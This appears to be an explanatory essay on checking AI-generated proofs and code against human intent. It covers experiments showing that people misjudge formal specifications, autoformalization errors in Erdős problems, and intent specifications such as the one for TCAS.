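Google DeepMind has attempted International Mathematical Olympiad problems in both formal and natural language. In 2024, its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, for 28 points out of 42. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then worked in Lean and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, a version of Gemini solved five problems for 35 points, working from the English problem statements and writing its proofs in English within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

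Gemini's advantage over AlphaProof may come from the year between the models rather than from its use of prose, since Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the same 2025 problems with proofs in Lean. The clearer difference is in how the proofs were checked. Lean had checked AlphaProof's before any person looked at them, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's line by line.

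In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to read those arguments in full. Where there is a Lean proof, they can begin with the theorem statement and the definitions it uses.

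## Can people tell whether a formal specification says what they want?

A verifier can't check whether a specification is the right one, so a person has to read it and decide. In the three experiments that most directly tested how well people do this, they were wrong between about a third and a little over half of the time. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Capture the flag

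Researchers who control robots with temporal logic often describe the rules they write in it as "interpretable". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim. Three cited relevant social science, and none reported a test on people other than its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification of the plans blue could follow. They had to decide whether *every* plan that met the specification would win.

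The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as `G` and `F`. Here is an invented example for a simpler game, in which one blue robot must reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one space of a red player:

```
F[0,30] (at_goal)  and  G[0,10] (distance_to_red > 1)
```

The first part requires the robot to be at the goal at some step from 0 to 30. The second requires it to keep away from red players at every step from 0 to 10. A robot that takes a safe, direct route to the goal meets both requirements and wins, so a reader who pictures only that robot will approve the specification. But a robot that brushes past a red player at step 15 and reaches the goal at step 28 also meets both requirements, even though it loses.

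Participants could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because blue could meet it and still lose. Choosing at random would get a third of the cases right. Always answering "valid" would get about 50%, because half of the cases were valid. The participants averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Participants tended to accept specifications. They were right more than half the time when a specification was valid, but less than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a faulty specification through.

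Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Neither did the length or nesting of the specifications, though all were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Those 13 participants were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

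### Making people show their work

In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a game like the one in the invented example. This time the only answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A control group just gave its answers. Two other groups had to draw routes for the robot first. They could answer "valid" only after drawing three routes that met the specification and won, and "invalid" only after drawing one that met it and lost. For one of these groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

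| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences were not significant. Someone who knew the answers to 30% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest would also be expected to score 65%. These results exclude eight people who had clearly given up. The 65% isn't evidence of improvement over the 45% in the earlier experiment, because that experiment had three possible answers instead of two.

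Drawing routes may have helped so little because three winning routes don't show that every route wins. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrong were more likely than those who answered right to have drawn routes that met the specification. They could apply the formula to a route, but they seem to have chosen routes a robot would take if it were trying to win. One participant instead imagined a robot that was trying to get tagged. If it couldn't, the participant then only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time.

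The leaning towards acceptance did not reappear in this experiment, since accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Participants were again about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

### Python assertions

Few of the people in those two experiments knew temporal logic well. Kaufman and Murali (2026) avoided this problem in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* by testing 86 Python programmers on assertions written in Python. About two thirds were professional developers. Each programmer received ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a postcondition written by a language model. The researchers told them to assume that each function was correct and to judge whether its postcondition described it accurately.

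One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. With shorter names, the faulty postcondition for it was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps each number that is in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. Both 1s pass, so it compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and fails. The condition `ret.count(v) == 1` counts occurrences in the result, which has no repeats, so it doesn't remove repeats from the first list, although it looks as if it does. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function accepted it.

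Across all the functions, programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their answers were right. At these rates, if half of a model's assertions are wrong, about 41% of those a programmer approves will be wrong.

The programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. But the pattern didn't hold for a function about matching parentheses, where 82% recognized the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

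Some assertions came with an English comment explaining them. Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact ones. The incomplete comments also raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a specification in plain English may therefore become more confident without judging the specification any better.

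In this experiment, "incorrect" meant that an assertion rejected at least one right result. An assertion that accepted every right result but also some wrong ones, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, still counted as correct. The programmers separately rated how completely each assertion described its function. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and Murali found a correlation of 0.18 between these ratings and a measure of how many bugs each assertion could detect. They take this as a sign that developers intuitively understand completeness, but a correlation that weak wouldn't help someone much in deciding whether to trust a particular assertion.

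### How people misread temporal logic

Some of the trouble comes from misunderstanding the operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied this in *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to temporal logic. Their study tested several groups of students who had taken a logic course, and 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before.

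One operator that caused trouble was `U`, usually read as "until". For the water tank, an engineer might write:

```
pumps_on U level_low
```

This formula requires the level to become low at some point and the pumps to run until then. Many people thought it allowed the level never to become low, as long as the pumps kept running. Half of the students in one group made this mistake when they translated formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 in another. The formula doesn't restrict the pumps once the level is low, but others thought the pumps had to stop then.

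The English sentence "The pumps run until the level is low" corrects neither mistake and somewhat encourages the second. Greenman and colleagues noticed that a participant could translate such a formula word for word without revealing what they thought it meant. This may be one reason putting specifications into English doesn't reliably help.

People also tended to read formulas as if they contained a `G` that wasn't there. In the earlier formula `G (level_high -> F pumps_off)`, the `G` applies the rule at every moment. Without it, the formula covers only the first moment, so it holds for a tank that starts half empty, even if the tank fills up an hour later and the pumps never turn off. Leaving out a `G` was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas themselves.

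Students got 23 to 24% of their translations from logic into English wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. From English into logic, the error rates were 47% for students and 28% for researchers. Reading formulas was easier than writing them, but the reading questions tested only whether people understood what a formula meant, not whether they could tell if it would guarantee the result somebody wanted.

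Siu and colleagues describe two other lines of research, both on Z, an older specification language. Vinter and others found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason about it logically. They relied on the shortcuts people use with ordinary language, especially when a specification referred to familiar real-world things. They also leaned towards accepting specifications.

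Bollin later tested students in a course on specification and verification. They correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols, 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues point out that the highest score was for recognizing symbols, which mostly requires recall, and that everyone tested was studying formal methods.

### Why did trained readers rate specifications so highly?

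A study published in April 2026 seems more encouraging. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 14 C functions, each with five sets of formal specifications, to 17 graduate students who had all taken courses in the specification language. People had written one set for each function, and four language-model tools had generated the others. Without knowing where each set came from, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

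The first two columns of figures below show the average ratings. The last two come from a larger test on 50 programs, in which Ma and colleagues used a verifier to measure how many of each tool's statements were correct and how many of the human-written statements those statements covered. The figures are for the versions of the tools that used GPT-5.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures the purpose | Correct statements | Human-written statements covered |
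|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 66.9% | 16.5% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 93.7% | 30.7% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 96.7% | 75.9% |
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 | | |

Ma and colleagues conclude that SpecSyn's specifications are "meaningful and useful for human understanding". But the students only rated how good the specifications seemed. They didn't have to predict what a program would do or find a fault, so they could misread a specification and still give it a 5. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, even on wrong answers.

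The table suggests that the ratings had more to do with how much a specification covered than with whether it was correct. About one in six of SpecGen's statements was incorrect, yet students rated its specifications about as highly as those written by people. Nearly all of Preguss's statements were correct, but they covered much less and its ratings were about a point lower. This is only suggestive, because the 14 functions were a small sample and SpecGen may have made fewer mistakes on them.

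The students could also see the code, so they could compare a specification with what the program did. But they weren't the people who had wanted the program, and they might have given a high rating to a specification that accurately described a mistake in the code.

### Would people do better in real work?

All of these tasks were small, and a specification for a real robot would usually be longer and harder to judge. But real reviewers have some advantages. An engineer who runs a water tank knows how it behaves, can spend days on a rule and has good reason to be careful. The people in the experiments were new to the task and typically spent a few minutes or less on each question. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their accuracy figures to robots in use.

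The experiments also made the job easier because participants were told exactly what was wanted, through the rules of a game or a description of a function. Someone commissioning a new design may not yet have worked out what they want.

Unfamiliar notation is a weaker explanation. It probably made the temporal logic tasks harder, and several participants complained about it. But neither English text nor decision trees improved accuracy significantly, and the Python programmers had trouble in a language they used regularly.

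Training looks more promising, though the evidence is mixed. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made fewer mistakes than students. In Vinter's work, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, but experience made no detectable difference among the Python programmers. There are now teaching tools such as Brown PLT's *LTL Tutor*, which detects a learner's misconceptions about temporal logic and sets practice questions to match.

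That kind of practice should help people who misread `U`, but it may help less when someone understands every symbol and imagines only a robot that behaves sensibly. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve looking for loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

Kaufman and Murali also had ten other programmers think aloud while judging five assertions each. These programmers got 39 of the 50 right, whereas people in the main experiment averaged a little over half on the same mix of assertions. Explaining their reasoning may have made them more careful, but ten people are too few to be sure, and nearly all had at least five years' experience, which could also explain the higher score.

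These programmers judged an assertion wrong 29 times. In 18 of those cases they used an example the assertion would handle wrongly, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A reviewer who suspects nothing may never look for such an example, so software that supplied some might help.

Hurley and colleagues propose automatically showing people a varied set of routes that only just meet the specification, but this might not be enough for the invented example. The robot that passes a red player at step 15 could have kept well away for the first ten steps, so its route wouldn't necessarily be close to breaking any rule in the specification. A program that had the rules of the game could find that route immediately, but it could also check the specification without a person's help. Without a description of what people want, a program has to guess which routes are worth asking about.

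Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them. A reviewer of the robot's specification might see one version that ends the ban on approaching red players at step 10 and another that ends it at step 30. Comparing the two would at least make the reviewer ask whether the ban should still apply at step 15.

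## What is lost when prose is translated into code or logic?

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses this example to show how a model can write plausible code for a reading the user didn't intend. Lahiri suggests a postcondition for a user who meant the second reading. With `nums` for the input and `out` for the result, it looks like this:

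```python
assert all(nums.count(n) == 1 for n in out)
assert all(n in out for n in nums if nums.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. This settles the ambiguity, because `[1, 2, 3, 4]` now fails. But the postcondition also accepts `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, which contains a duplicate that wasn't in the input, because neither line limits how often a number may appear in the result.

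A verifier couldn't have caught this mistake, because the user's wish isn't a formal text. Someone could write the wish in a formal language for a machine to compare with the specification, but a verifier couldn't check that second translation against the wish either. Lahiri concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. Only the user can test whether a program belongs to this set. A good specification should allow every program in the set, but it will usually allow others too, because people leave out details. For example, a user who asks for a new file at a certain location may not mention who should own the file, and no translation can recover that from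 the request.

The Astrogator system has the user confirm a formal query worded much like English, then checks generated code against it. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for configuring computers, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Those figures measure how well it compares code with a query, and that comparison helps only if the user has confirmed the right query. The experiments with temporal logic and Python assertions give little reason to assume that users will.

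### Sound and complete specifications

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct result and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. The condition `True` is sound but rejects nothing, and `False` is complete but rejects even correct results. The postcondition for removing duplicates is sound but incomplete.

Lahiri describes a way to estimate both properties from tests, before anyone has written the program. Each test pairs an input with its correct output. The specification should accept all of these pairs and reject copies whose outputs have been changed to wrong ones. The share of wrong outputs it rejects is the estimate of completeness.

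One of Lahiri's examples is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that none be repeated. For the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, it accepts the correct answer, `[2, 3]`. It rejects `[2, 3, 4]`, because 4 isn't in the first list, and `[2, 2, 3]`, because 2 is repeated. But it also accepts `[2]` and the empty list, so it would score 50% for rejecting two of these four wrong outputs.

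Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Automated testing revealed the gap, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it by requiring that everything in both lists also be in the result. Across the evaluation, automated tests found three wrongly labelled specifications and two with copying errors, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

The score depends on which wrong outputs someone tries. With only `[2, 3, 4]` and `[2, 2, 3]`, the same specification would have scored 100%. The soundness estimate has a similar weakness, since a specification may accept every correct output in the tests and still reject one the tests omit. If whoever supplies the correct outputs has misunderstood the user, the specification can also score perfectly on both measures and still be wrong.

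### How good are the specifications that models write?

Researchers can also test a specification on whole programs. Defects4J, for example, contains real bugs from large Java projects, with a faulty and a repaired version of each program. A good postcondition should hold in the repaired version and fail in the faulty one. In work from 2024 that Lahiri describes, model-written postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from program runs.

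In *Breaking the Myth*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) trained a small model that did about as well as GPT-4o on the same collection. Its postconditions were correct for 43% of the functions, judging by the tests, and caught about 11% of the bugs.

They also discuss a postcondition from an earlier method, for a function that puts a piece of text into a web page as a tooltip. The function must replace special characters, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`. The postcondition was:

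```
ret != null && ret.contains(toolTipText)
```

Zhang and colleagues call this postcondition incomplete because it accepts a function that inserts the raw text unchanged. It's also unsound because it rejects correct output. If the text is `a < b`, the correct output contains `a &lt; b` instead of the original text. Tests without special characters would reveal neither fault.

Their own model corrected this by comparing the result with the output of the project's existing function for replacing special characters. This postcondition is better, but it can't detect a fault in the existing function, because the fault would appear on both sides of the comparison.

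*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, the source of the assertion about sorted intervals, tested whether assertions placed in the middle of programs catch mutants, which are broken versions of correct programs. To build its training data, the paper had a language model make plausible one-line mistakes, such as updating the wrong variable, and kept only mutants that passed at least one test and failed at least one. An assertion counts as having missed a mutant only if the program reaches the assertion and the changed line comes before it.

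| Model | Assertions that can run | Correct runs on which they hold | Mutants they reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| The same, after training | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| The same, after training | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Without special training, the larger model usually wrote assertions that could run, but these rejected only about a quarter of the mutants. The smaller model was trained on assertions that had held on every correct run and rejected at least 90% of the mutants they could have caught. Its own assertions then rejected more mutants than the larger model's, but they held on fewer than half of the correct runs, so a programmer who used them would get many false alarms.

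Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked for a *full* postcondition, which is harder because it must be both sound and complete. Soundness alone can be easy. They cite an earlier study in which two small models wrote partial postconditions, such as a check that the result isn't empty, and 99% were sound.

One study gave 24 models English descriptions of 40 programs and compared each answer with a human-written postcondition, using both correct and incorrect outputs. The models generally did well, and the commercial ones were often nearly right when they failed. But none solved every task, even with ten attempts at each.

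All the models failed one task. The program receives a list of strings and must return the one with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as the same *letter* at least twice in a row. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests but failed those that checked whether "11" counts. By the description it doesn't, because 1 is a digit. Prasetya and colleagues admit that a human programmer might miss this too. A real client who wrote "letter" might have meant any character, and only the client could say which postcondition was right.

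The comparison depended heavily on the tests. The handwritten tests exercised every branch of every program, but 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 answers that passed them failed when Prasetya and colleagues added automatically generated tests.

These models are now old, and current ones should do better. In the SpecSyn test described earlier, nearly all of the statements the tool wrote with GPT-5 were correct, but they still covered only about three quarters of the human-written ones. GPT-5.5's low score on VeriContest is more recent, but it doesn't measure translation alone.

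### Erdős problem 124

In mathematics, *autoformalization* is the machine translation of a prose statement into a formal language such as Lean. Lahiri distinguishes it from formalizing a user's intent because autoformalization aims to be faithful to a complete source text, whereas a user's request is usually incomplete. But the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind show that a mathematical text can be incomplete too.

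Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, began collecting these problems on a website in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems stated in Lean, includes many of them. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev of the company Harmonic ran its system Aristotle on problem 124, and within hours Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted.

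The problem starts with a few whole numbers, all at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Each has a list of its powers, starting with 1, so the list for 3 is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The starting numbers must be chosen so that if we subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals, the total is at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 it is exactly 1, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

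The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Take any power `x` greater than 1 from the lists. If `d` is one of the starting numbers and `d^m` is its first power that is at least `x`, then the powers of `d` below `x` add up to:

```
1 + d + ... + d^(m-1)  =  (d^m - 1)/(d - 1)  >=  (x - 1)/(d - 1)
```

Adding this up over all the starting numbers gives at least `x - 1`, because the reciprocals total at least 1. So each power is at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones. If the smaller powers can make every whole number up to their sum, then also using `x` extends that range without a gap. Repeating this reaches every whole number. The general principle is called Brown's criterion.

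The argument depends on the 1s at the start of the lists. Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper. Their lists omit the 1s and possibly more of the early powers. Without the 1s, the lists for 3, 4 and 7 start with 3, 4 and 7, and no sum makes 5. The argument fails at the first entry, and it is no longer obvious whether the gaps eventually stop. The harder version also has to require that the starting numbers have no common factor, because if they were all even, every sum would be even too.

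Aristotle solved the easier version, which Erdős stated in two problem collections dated 1997. On November 30, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was right, and that there seemed to be some issue with DeepMind's version. About two and a half hours later, Bloom wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. But the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version.

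Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes two other views. Alexeev believed the Lean statement was a faithful version of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on Bloom's website. The mathematician Terence Tao said Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved it. These views are compatible, since the Lean statement can be stronger than the text on the website and weaker than the question in the 1996 paper.

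So the loss probably happened between one piece of prose and another, before anyone used Lean. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant to ask the harder question and miswrote it. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which suggests that its authors overlooked it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credits them with proving the case of 3, 4 and 7 with the 1s included, although the short argument covers that case and every other. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant.

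DeepMind's library now states the two versions as separate theorems. One allows the 1s and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the solution. The other excludes them and includes the condition about common factors.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In other cases the translation into Lean was wrong. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement. A system that searches for any proof Lean will accept is well suited to finding such errors, even if nobody designed it to do so.

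Erdős Problem 728 was stated too vaguely for anyone to be sure what a faithful formal translation would be. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle on January 4, 2026, but it settled only one reading of the problem, which may not have been the intended one. Two days later, Aristotle used a response from GPT-5.2 Pro to produce another proof, and people then accepted the problem as fully resolved.

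Figures from Google DeepMind suggest how common the difficulty is. Its graders reviewed 200 AI-generated candidate solutions to Erdős problems. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof could expose the 137 flawed solutions, but the 50 that were not meaningfully correct were already technically correct. In Myers and Asher (2026), an exchange between Lean users, Joseph Myers similarly said that formalization helps to separate flawed solutions from correct ones but is much less help in deciding whether the solutions prove anything interesting.

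Benchmark designers therefore have people compare the formal statements with the original problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures in Lean, 50 of them from DeepMind's library. Another 17 problems had no statement there. One author checked each machine-translated statement against the original problem and chose between versions when the library had several.

Even a careful translation can change the question. One benchmark includes the problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark needs statements that a model can prove or disprove, so it turns the problem into three conjectures, one for each number. A model that disproved the conjecture that the answer is 5 would settle one of the three and make real progress, but the answer to the original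 question could still be 6 or 7.

Comparing the formal statement with the prose matters even more when one system writes both the statement and the proof. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) describes giving AxiomProver a prose version of a conjecture and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. If the system had mistranslated the conjecture, it could have proved the wrong statement, and Lean would have accepted the proof. AxiomProver put the statement and proof in separate files, so readers know which file to compare with the conjecture.

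### Translating back into prose

One partial remedy is to translate the formal text back into prose and compare the result with the original. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) gives an example. ChatGPT drafted a proof in prose, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The human authors then noticed a gap in the draft, where a rule meant to send different numbers to different places sometimes sent two to the same place.

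This was confusing, because Lean had already accepted the proof. The authors translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out what had happened, and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. They used the new rule in their paper. They had known from Lean's acceptance that the theorem was proved, but not that the proof was different from their own.

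Back-translation is less reliable for finding omissions in the formal text. An accurate English version of the postcondition for removing duplicates would be "Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result." Like the formula, this sentence omits any limit on repeats in the result, but a user could easily approve it because it sounds complete.

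A model's translation might also be stronger than the formula. If the model has seen the user's request, it may describe the same postcondition as "the result contains each unique number once", which is what the user wants but more than the formula requires. The user would then approve a stronger postcondition than the one the verifier uses. A translator that hasn't seen the request can't borrow from it, but could make the same mistake by guessing well what the formula is for.

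For problem 124, even a perfect translation back into prose would not have revealed a discrepancy, because it would have produced the easier question in nearly the same words as on Bloom's website.

### Comparing two formalizations

Another remedy is to have two people or models translate the request separately, then test whether the translations are equivalent. For specifications, a solver can look for an input and output that one accepts and the other rejects. The two readings of "remove duplicates" give different outputs for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, so the test would expose the ambiguity. A comparison of this kind exposed the unclear requirements for the dialysis machine.

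Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the translators usually work from the same text. Two models that translated the easier version of problem 124 would both include the 1s, and Lean could prove their statements equivalent. The models may also have learned similar habits from similar training data. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 come from different companies, but both counted "11" as a stutter.

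Proving two mathematical statements equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because in standard logic any two true statements are equivalent. "2 + 2 = 4 if and only if there are infinitely many primes" is a theorem, and Lean can prove it by proving each side separately. Once Aristotle had proved the easier version of problem 124, Lean could have shown that version to be equivalent to any other theorem in Lean's library. The equivalence test is therefore informative only if the proof derives each statement from the other without proving either on its own, for example by rewriting definitions. Program specifications mostly avoid this problem, because two equivalent specifications have to agree on every input and output.

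When two translations of the same prose disagree, somebody has to choose between them. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that has a model write several candidate programs. It looks for inputs on which the programs give different results and asks the user about those inputs. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats.

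In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. TiCoder's questions are about particular cases, so the user doesn't have to read a formula. But it looks for cases where the candidate programs give different results. If every candidate counted "11" as a stutter, TiCoder would have no basis for asking the user about digits.

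## Which kinds of design knowledge can each medium carry?

A translation can be free of mistakes and still lose knowledge, because the new medium may have no way to express it. Suppose a model's notes for the storage room read "Use steel, because the roof leaked last winter and timber might rot. Timber would be cheaper if the owner has mended the roof, but that isn't certain." If the program written from these notes contains only `material = "steel"`, it records the decision but omits the reason, the rejected alternative and the doubt about whether the roof has been mended.

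### What developers can't find in the code

Developers often look for this kind of knowledge in code. In 2010, LaToza and Myers, in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft what hard-to-answer questions about code they had recently had. The answers contained 371 questions, which they sorted into 21 categories. The largest category, with 42 questions, was about reasons:

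| Question about reasons | Reports |
|---|---|
| Why wasn't it done this other way? | 15 |
| Why was it done this way? | 14 |
| Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack? | 9 |
| How did this ever work? | 4 |

These 42 questions are only 11% of the total, and LaToza and Myers found that no single hard question dominated. The developers all worked for one company and reported what they remembered, so the counts don't measure how often the questions come up or how much time they take.

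LaToza and Myers also knew of no research that addressed any of the questions about reasons. By contrast, a developer who wanted to know where a variable last changed could in some cases use a tool that records a program as it runs. Reasons are harder to recover because two programmers can write the same line for different reasons, and you can't tell from the line alone which reason was the real one. A language model that reads the line can suggest a likely reason, but it can't confirm that reason from the line alone either.

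### Eight kinds of knowledge

The table below sorts design knowledge into eight kinds. An *interface* is the set of rules for using one part of a system from another. The *surroundings* are everything outside the thing being designed, including its users. *Tacit knowledge* is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. "Code" here means only what the machine runs, so comments count as prose.

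| Kind of knowledge | Prose | Code | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | In outline | In full, whether wanted or not | Exactly, as far as someone specified it |
| Limits that must never be broken | Yes, but often vaguely | As assertions, for the current run | Yes, for every run |
| Interfaces | Yes, with gaps | Names and types, but few rules of use | Yes, including rules of use |
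| Assumptions about the surroundings | Yes | Mostly buried in numbers | Yes, as unproved premises |
| Priorities among goals | Yes | Only their results | Rankings and weights |
| Reasons and rejected alternatives | Yes | No | How the reasons bear on one another |
| Degree of confidence | Yes, roughly | As probabilities | As probabilities |
| Tacit knowledge | Hints and examples | Imitations learned from examples | Almost none |

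Code contains all of a program's behaviour but doesn't mark which parts were intended, which is why nine reports included a question about whether something was deliberate. A program can also stay within a limit that isn't written in its code. For example, a pump program may never go above 8 bar only because the highest setting in its table is 7, and the next programmer, who can't see the limit in the code, may add a setting of 9.

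A programmer can read some parts of an interface directly from the code, such as a function's name and the types of its inputs. But 17 of the developers' questions in the survey were about what LaToza and Myers call contracts, such as what a piece of code assumes about its inputs or in what order to call a set of functions. A formal specification can state such rules as preconditions and postconditions.

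### A specification for preventing midair collisions

TCAS II is a device on most commercial aircraft that helps prevent midair collisions. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, calculates from the replies which aircraft are a threat, and displays an instruction to climb or descend. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses it in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* to illustrate the *intent specification*, a document that records a design together with the reasons for it. An intent specification has seven levels, with links between related entries, so an engineer can trace a piece of logic back to the goal behind it.

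| Level | What it holds | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Management | Project plans, safety plan, progress | Prose |
| 1. Purpose | Goals, requirements, limits, assumptions, hazards, known limitations | Numbered prose |
| 2. Design principles | The physics and engineering behind the design, and its trade-offs | Prose with formulas |
| 3. Architecture | What each component must do | Formal tables that a machine can run, with English descriptions |
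| 4. Design representation | Software and hardware designs | Design documents |
| 5. Physical representation | The finished software and instructions for assembling hardware | Code and assembly instructions |
| 6. Operations | Manuals, audit procedures, error reports | Prose |

A level 1 requirement is that TCAS must protect any two aircraft approaching each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots. The entry below it records the assumption that a commercial aircraft can fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them can approach head-on at twice that speed. A program needs only the 1,200, but if airliners became faster, an engineer would need the assumption to know that the number had to change. Leveson warns that without such records, numbers "tend to become 'gospel'" and everyone is afraid to change them.

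Another requirement covers traffic of up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. It is based on the assumption that traffic might become this dense by 1990 and that this would be the maximum "over the next 20 years". The 20 years could start in 1990 or when the sentence was written, but they have passed either way, so anyone who reads the entry today can see that the requirement needs checking.

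Level 2 explains that TCAS measures danger mainly by time, because the time left until two aircraft are closest matters more than the distance between them. It estimates this time in seconds, called tau, with a formula:

```
tau = 3600 * distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots
```

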